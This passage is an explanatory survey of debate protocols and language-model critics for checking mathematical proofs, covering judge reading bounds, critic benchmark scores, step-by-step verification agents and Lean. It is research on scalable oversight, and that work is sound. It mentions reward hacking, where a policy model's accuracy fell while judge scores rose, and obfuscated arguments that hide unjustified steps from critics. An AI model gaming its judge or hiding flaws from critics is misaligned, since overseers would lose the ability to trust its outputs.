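The computation the estimator needs also grows very fast with the number of parts in each split. The bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts and about 10⁹⁰ for a hundred. The proof finds the estimator with a procedure that relies on knowing the true answers, so nobody could run it. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one. The July 2026 version corrects the original theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

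A prover does badly if it can't expand an unjustified step, because the estimator can give the step a low rating and the prover can't show that the rating is wrong. Sound but unstable arguments fail too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name mathematical proofs as a likely case, because one false line can make a proof collapse. The protocol is therefore safe but not very useful for mathematical proofs, where critics most often meet the word "clearly". The researchers suggest that debaters might write the mathematical parts in Lean and use probabilities only for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

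### How little of a debate the judge has to read

A debate can be very long even if the judge's part is small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out the smallest number of bits a judge has to read.

Suppose an answer comes from a computation with 1,024 elementary operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the result of every operation, and the critic gives the number of one operation whose result it says is wrong. The judge reads 10 bits for that number and three more for the operation's two inputs and claimed result. These 13 bits are enough to tell whether the operation was done correctly. Doubling the number of operations adds one bit to what the judge must read.

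For every problem that debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't do much better, because when an answer depends on all n bits of an input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20, which is close to the minimum. Harder problems can take more. For example, their method takes 43 bits for a computation with a trillion operations.

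This result concerns how much the judge must read, not how the critic finds the flaw. If the claimant's list is short enough for the critic to go through, the judge can confirm a false or missing entry after reading a handful of bits. But in an obfuscated argument the critic doesn't know which number to write, so the unjustified step isn't caught. The general result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether judges could read so little if that power were limited.

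### Evidence from language models

The direct evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in practice still comes from the human physics debates of 2020. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate is referring to those debates when it says obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments. Experiments with language models have begun to test debate itself, but they bear less directly on obfuscation.

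In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their study as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and designed the rewards to match the theory. They examined how the incentives can go wrong. The theorem leaves this open because it doesn't guarantee that training will find the strategies it describes.

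Results from mathematics problems with known answers are more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training one language model using scores from another that acted as judge. The scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with an opponent reduced this problem, evidently because the opponent exposed enough bad answers to make a difference. This result provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, where the opponent can detect that an answer is bad but can't find the fault.

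The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on tasks in programming, logic and mathematics. In results updated in June 2026, debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when judging debates between copies of the stronger Opus 4.6. All the theorems assume that the judge can settle the last small claim correctly, and splitting an argument into smaller pieces doesn't help a judge who can't.

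## How language-model critics handle missing justifications

A debate still ends with a judge deciding one last small claim, and in recent experiments that judge has often been a language model. A judge that can't tell a harmless omission from a fatal one may get even a small claim wrong.

In *FATE*, a set of algebra problems for testing models, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) give an example of an omission that is easy to miss. They asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that specialises in computer-checked proofs, to show that no group with 396 elements is simple. A *group* is a set of operations, such as the 24 ways to rearrange four cards, in which one operation followed by another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation has one that undoes it. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside it, and always contains the *identity*, the operation that changes nothing. A *simple* group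 cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number cannot be factored into smaller numbers.

The number 396 is 4 × 9 × 11. Theorems that Ludwig Sylow published in 1872 limit how many subgroups of sizes 4, 9 and 11 such a group can have. If the group is simple, it must have 12 subgroups of size 11 and 22 of size 9. The number of subgroups of size 4 could take several values. For the case of 99, the model counted the elements like this, leaving out the identity:

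| Size of subgroup | Number of subgroups | Other elements in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 9 | 22 | 8 | 176 |
| 4 | 99 | 3 | 297 |

The totals add up to 593, which is more than 396, so the model declared a contradiction.

The sum is valid only if no two of these subgroups share an element other than the identity. Two different subgroups of size 11 can't, because the size of their overlap must divide 11. But two subgroups of size 9 can share three elements, and two of size 4 can share two, so the model may have counted some elements more than once. The model's proof doesn't rule this out. Jiang and colleagues classify the fault as a gap, meaning that the reasoning heads in the right direction but leaves a key, nontrivial step unproved.

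Overlaps like this do occur. The group of 24 rearrangements of four cards has three subgroups of size 8 and four of size 3. The model's method would count 3 × 7 + 4 × 2 = 29 elements besides the identity, when there are only 23, and so "prove" that this group doesn't exist. The count is too high because the three subgroups of size 8 have four elements in common. This example shows that such overlaps are possible in general, but they might still have been impossible in a simple group with 396 elements.

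A critic can't refute the model's conclusion, because it is true and has a short proof. If the group were simple, it would have 12 subgroups of size 11, and Sylow's theorems would also give it a subgroup of size 396/12 = 33. Every group of size 33 contains an element that returns to the identity only after 33 repetitions. Each element of the simple group would also rearrange the 12 subgroups of size 11, no two in the same way. But no rearrangement of 12 objects takes exactly 33 repetitions to return to the start, because it would need a cycle of 11 objects and a separate cycle of three, for a total of 14 objects.

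A critic who finds this proof has confirmed the theorem but not the model's count, which is the substitution problem again. To repair the count, the critic must rule out the overlaps. For subgroups of size 9, one natural way to do this leads to a case that needs the same fact about 33 repetitions. The critic must also handle the other possible numbers of subgroups of size 4. If there are 33 of them, the count is exactly 396, including the identity, so there is no contradiction even without overlaps.

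### Whether critics miss gaps more often than false statements

Huang and Yang thought that the checking model in their olympiad pipeline seldom missed critical errors but tended to report too many justification gaps. If it did miss a critical error, they thought a few more runs would very likely catch it. Steps that it reported as critical errors almost always needed some revision, even when the error wasn't critical. Huang and Yang used another model call to delete mistaken complaints before the solver saw them. They based their views on watching the checker for a long time and did not measure how often it was right.

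Pandit and colleagues did measure critics, in October 2025. Human experts had marked 1,080 of Hard2Verify's steps correct and 780 incorrect, in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems. Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to mark the same steps. These are eight of the results:

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
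| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker critics approved nearly everything. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

GPT-5, the best critic, also had trouble locating faults. It rejected 94% of the solutions that contained an error, but when Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first faulty step, it named the right one in only 63% of the flawed solutions. It may have rejected some solutions for the wrong reason, or noticed the error only at a later step.

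We can't tell from the scores whether critics miss gaps more often than false statements, because the label "incorrect" covers both. It also covers valid inferences from an incorrect step. If step 3 is wrong and step 4 follows from it, both count as incorrect, so a critic that overlooks one early mistake can also lose marks for several valid inferences after it.

The annotators marked some steps correct despite gaps. When a solution said that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to fill the gap themselves by working out whether the argument carried over, and they marked the step correct if it did. They marked unfounded leaps incorrect.

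Pandit and colleagues gave the critics a looser definition of a correct step than they gave the annotators, which may explain some of the critics' leniency towards gaps. The annotators had to ask whether each conclusion could be deduced from earlier correct steps. The critics' instructions called a step correct if its content was correct and "logically consistent" with what came before. As far as anyone knows, Goldbach's conjecture meets both conditions. A critic who followed these instructions exactly could therefore pass "clearly, C", while an annotator should fail it.

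Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, and repeatedly found that it accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients matched. This doesn't follow, since x² and 2x are equal at x = 2. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. These examples show that a critic can miss a gap, but we would need to count gaps and falsehoods separately to know which it misses more.

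A missing justification can look like a citation. When Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for a proof about an infinite group, it stated in one step that the centre of the group is trivial and added, "This is a theorem." The theorem is equivalent to the problem the model was asked to solve, so a critic who looked it up and found it true would still have to notice that the proof was circular.

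False statements can also be hard to catch. On a problem about Gorenstein rings, a class of algebraic structures, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 relied on the same false criterion in every attempt that Jiang and colleagues examined. A critic built on one of those models would presumably accept it too. Trying n = 40 takes only arithmetic, but refuting this criterion takes more knowledge of the subject than the writer has.

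Extra reasoning made critics better. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 61 to 75 on a scale that penalises a critic for being either too strict or too lenient. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. They attribute this to a critic's need to work through a proof in order, which means repeated quick readings can't replace a slow one. The same would apply to a critic trying to fill a gap, though they didn't test that separately.

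Pandit and colleagues are optimistic that checking is easier than solving. They had each of the three models that wrote solutions mark its own, and on most problems the model marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right. This is easy to achieve, because a critic that approves every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are right, and so scores the same as a checker and as a solver. To score higher as a checker, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

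### Making the critic write out each step

Huang and Yang forbade their checker to fill gaps. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Yifeng Sun took the opposite approach and told an AI agent to write out every step in detail. The agent has to reach the same conclusion by the same route as the original, and it lists everything the step uses: earlier statements in the proof, results from outside, and trivial background facts. For each outside result it must give either a proof or a precise source. The agent then puts the step into one of three states:

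- A step is *verified* if the written-out argument is complete and every outside result has support.
- A step is *flawed* if the agent can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. A second pass checks whether the complaint is only about wording or convention, and if so reopens the step.
- Any other step is *open*.

Under these rules, the agent may not call a step flawed just because it failed to prove the step, since someone else might be able to. But the agent rejects the whole proof after five attempts in a row without progress, so the final verdict doesn't distinguish a flawed step from an unresolved one. A reader can still check the record to see which caused the rejection.

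When checking the proof about 396 elements, such an agent should discover that the count works only if the subgroups don't overlap. It couldn't use the short proof about 33 repetitions instead, because Sun's instructions forbid it to replace the writer's inference with a different argument. If it could neither rule out overlaps nor refute the inference, the step would stay open and the proof would correctly fail.

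Sun tested the agent on 21 research-level proofs, mostly written by AI systems, for problems from the First Proof project. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's Codex, and Sun compared it with three simpler critics. To get credit for an invalid proof, a critic had to reject it and identify a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

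| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-writing agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent accepted no invalid proofs but rejected three valid ones. The critic that read one sentence at a time also made three errors, accepting one invalid proof and rejecting two valid ones. Writing out the steps may therefore have made the critic stricter without making it more accurate, but even that is uncertain with so few proofs. A critic that misses one in five invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

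All three simpler critics repeatedly accepted one invalid proof by Aletheia, a mathematics agent. The proof relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. If one finite shape wraps exactly twice around another, the first shape's Euler characteristic is twice the second's. Aletheia extended this rule to infinite shapes, where it can fail, and built the rest of the proof on that false claim, which sounded like a textbook fact. Sun credits the critic agent's success to the requirement that it trace outside results. Asking for a source may be enough to expose an error like this, without the critic having to find a missing argument.

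The three false rejections happened because the agent lacked context that the experts had. In one proof, the experts took for granted that a certain group was "linear", as everyone who works on such groups does. The agent didn't know this convention and wouldn't add the assumption, but it accepted the proof once Sun supplied a reference solution. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described in the problem only as positive semidefinite. The agent objected because such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, as does the one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The experts had in mind matrices that come up in practice, whose diagonal entries are positive. The agent was arguably right about the problem as written, but these two rejections count as errors because the experts accepted the proofs.

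The test material was public, so the models might have seen discussions of these proofs. Sun discarded and repeated any runs whose logs mentioned First Proof. As a further check, Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro only to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", and it correctly judged all 21 proofs. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof material online. If it hadn't, a one-line prompt to a different model outperformed Sun's entire setup. Telling these explanations apart would require new proofs that no model has seen.

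### Checking one complaint at a time

Once a critic has named a possible error, a second critic can ignore most of the proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested whether this makes judging easier. They measured AUROC, the chance that a critic gives a worse score to a randomly chosen bad item than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect critic has an AUROC of 1. On research-level proofs from First Proof, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged particular complaints about them.

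The higher score covers only part of the work, because something else had already decided where to look. Nie and colleagues therefore built a complete system, OSVerify, that does both parts:

1. A model splits the solution in two and then splits each half again, unless a part is already too small to divide.
2. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, with the full text always available.
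3. A second model, the *validator*, judges each proposed error 16 times. It calls the error not real, minor or substantial.
4. The system scores the solution by its worst proposed error and rejects it if that score is too high.

They designed it for projects where AI systems produce far more proofs than experts can read. Valid proofs are rare in those projects and losing one is a serious loss, so they capped the share of valid solutions a critic could reject and compared how many invalid ones it caught. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b when it could reject at most 5% of valid solutions. "Voting" means asking the model about the whole solution 16 times.

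| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one in 100 candidate proofs is valid and the First Proof rates apply, an expert who reads every proof that passes the vote will read about 68 for each valid one. With untrained OSVerify, the expert will read about 45. Taking more votes from the same critic eventually stops helping.

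Two features of the test probably make these figures better than they would be in use. Nie and colleagues chose each rejection threshold using the valid solutions in the test itself. In Putnam100, the valid solutions were official ones and the invalid ones came from models, so a validator could score higher by recognising the style. This might explain part of the large improvement that training produced on Putnam100, though training also improved results on First Proof.

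The same approach improved an existing critic, Barkallah and colleagues' module-by-module grader, which Nie and colleagues ran with gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify. When no false rejections were allowed, voting on the grader's verdicts caught none of the invalid solutions, evidently because the grader rejected some valid solution as consistently as any invalid one. Under the same limit, having a validator check each of the grader's complaints caught 92.6% of them. With a 5% limit on false rejections, voting caught 89.6% and the validator method caught 94.4%. The grader was already finding most of the real faults, and the validator mainly dismissed false alarms.

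The validator's three labels don't distinguish false statements from missing arguments, though pointing out the fault probably helps the validator less when an argument is missing. If the complaint is that n² + n + 41 is not prime at n = 40, the validator can check this with one multiplication. If the complaint is that the subgroups in the 396 proof might overlap, it can quickly confirm that the proof never rules this out. The first critic has already found the gap, but to choose between "minor" and "substantial", the validator still has to judge how hard the gap would be to fill.

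Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on stronger commercial models and used it to review 11 preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The mistakes were repairable, and the main conclusions held up after revision, but authors would still want to know about them. Nie and colleagues do not say how many false complaints the experts had to read.

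OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Neither human readers nor 12 rounds of review using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had caught it. Strong models can evidently read a proof many times and still miss an error that a more systematic search finds.

### Proof assistants, which accept no gaps

Lean is a *proof assistant*. The writer states a theorem and then gives commands called *tactics*, while the program keeps a list of what remains to be proved. The proof is finished only when the list is empty. To count different elements in the 396 proof by adding up the sizes of the subgroups, the writer would have to prove that the subgroups don't overlap. Lean would require that proof even if no human critic had thought to ask about overlap.

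Lean has an equivalent of "clearly", the word "sorry", which a writer can type in place of an argument. Lean provisionally accepts the step and checks the rest, but it records that the proof is incomplete, and anyone can search for the word. In one unfinished proof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote "sorry" three times and labelled the missing parts as continuity, injectivity and surjectivity. Jiang and colleagues counted a proof only if it contained no "sorry", and they checked that the model hadn't altered the theorem to make it easier.

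Writing for Lean can also lead a model to find its own mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was working on a group with 1,785 elements and had written a formula for the total. When it tried to express the formula in Lean, it found that it had counted only elements of prime order (those that return to the identity after a prime number of repetitions), and it corrected the count.

In 2025, models could seldom translate a correct proof into Lean. FATE includes 100 problems at about the level of graduate exams (FATE-H) and 100 harder ones at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams (FATE-X). Models usually wrote an ordinary proof first and then tried to put it into Lean. Experts marked the ordinary proof from one attempt at each problem, and Lean checked 64 attempts at each.

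| Model | FATE-H, ordinary proof | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, ordinary proof | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

A critic that insisted on Lean would have rejected all 71 of DeepSeek-R1's correct proofs on FATE-H. In 70 of them, the Lean version cited theorems that weren't in Lean's library or used real ones incorrectly. Having to write Lean also seems to have made the model's mathematical reasoning worse. On FATE-X, its ordinary proofs were right 43% of the time when Jiang and colleagues asked only for those, and 33% when they asked for Lean as well.

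We can infer little about current systems from these scores, given the Lean proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude have since produced. Some of the work of formalization doesn't depend on how well a model writes Lean. Lean's main library, Mathlib, had over 1.7 million lines from more than 550 contributors in 2025, yet 38 of the FATE-X problems used concepts it didn't define. Before anyone could attempt a proof, five specialists had to translate the 200 problem statements into Lean, in five workshops of more than five hours each. Two reviewers then spent over 20 hours each correcting the translations. A mistranslated statement is dangerous because Lean would still accept a valid proof of it, even though it's the wrong theorem.
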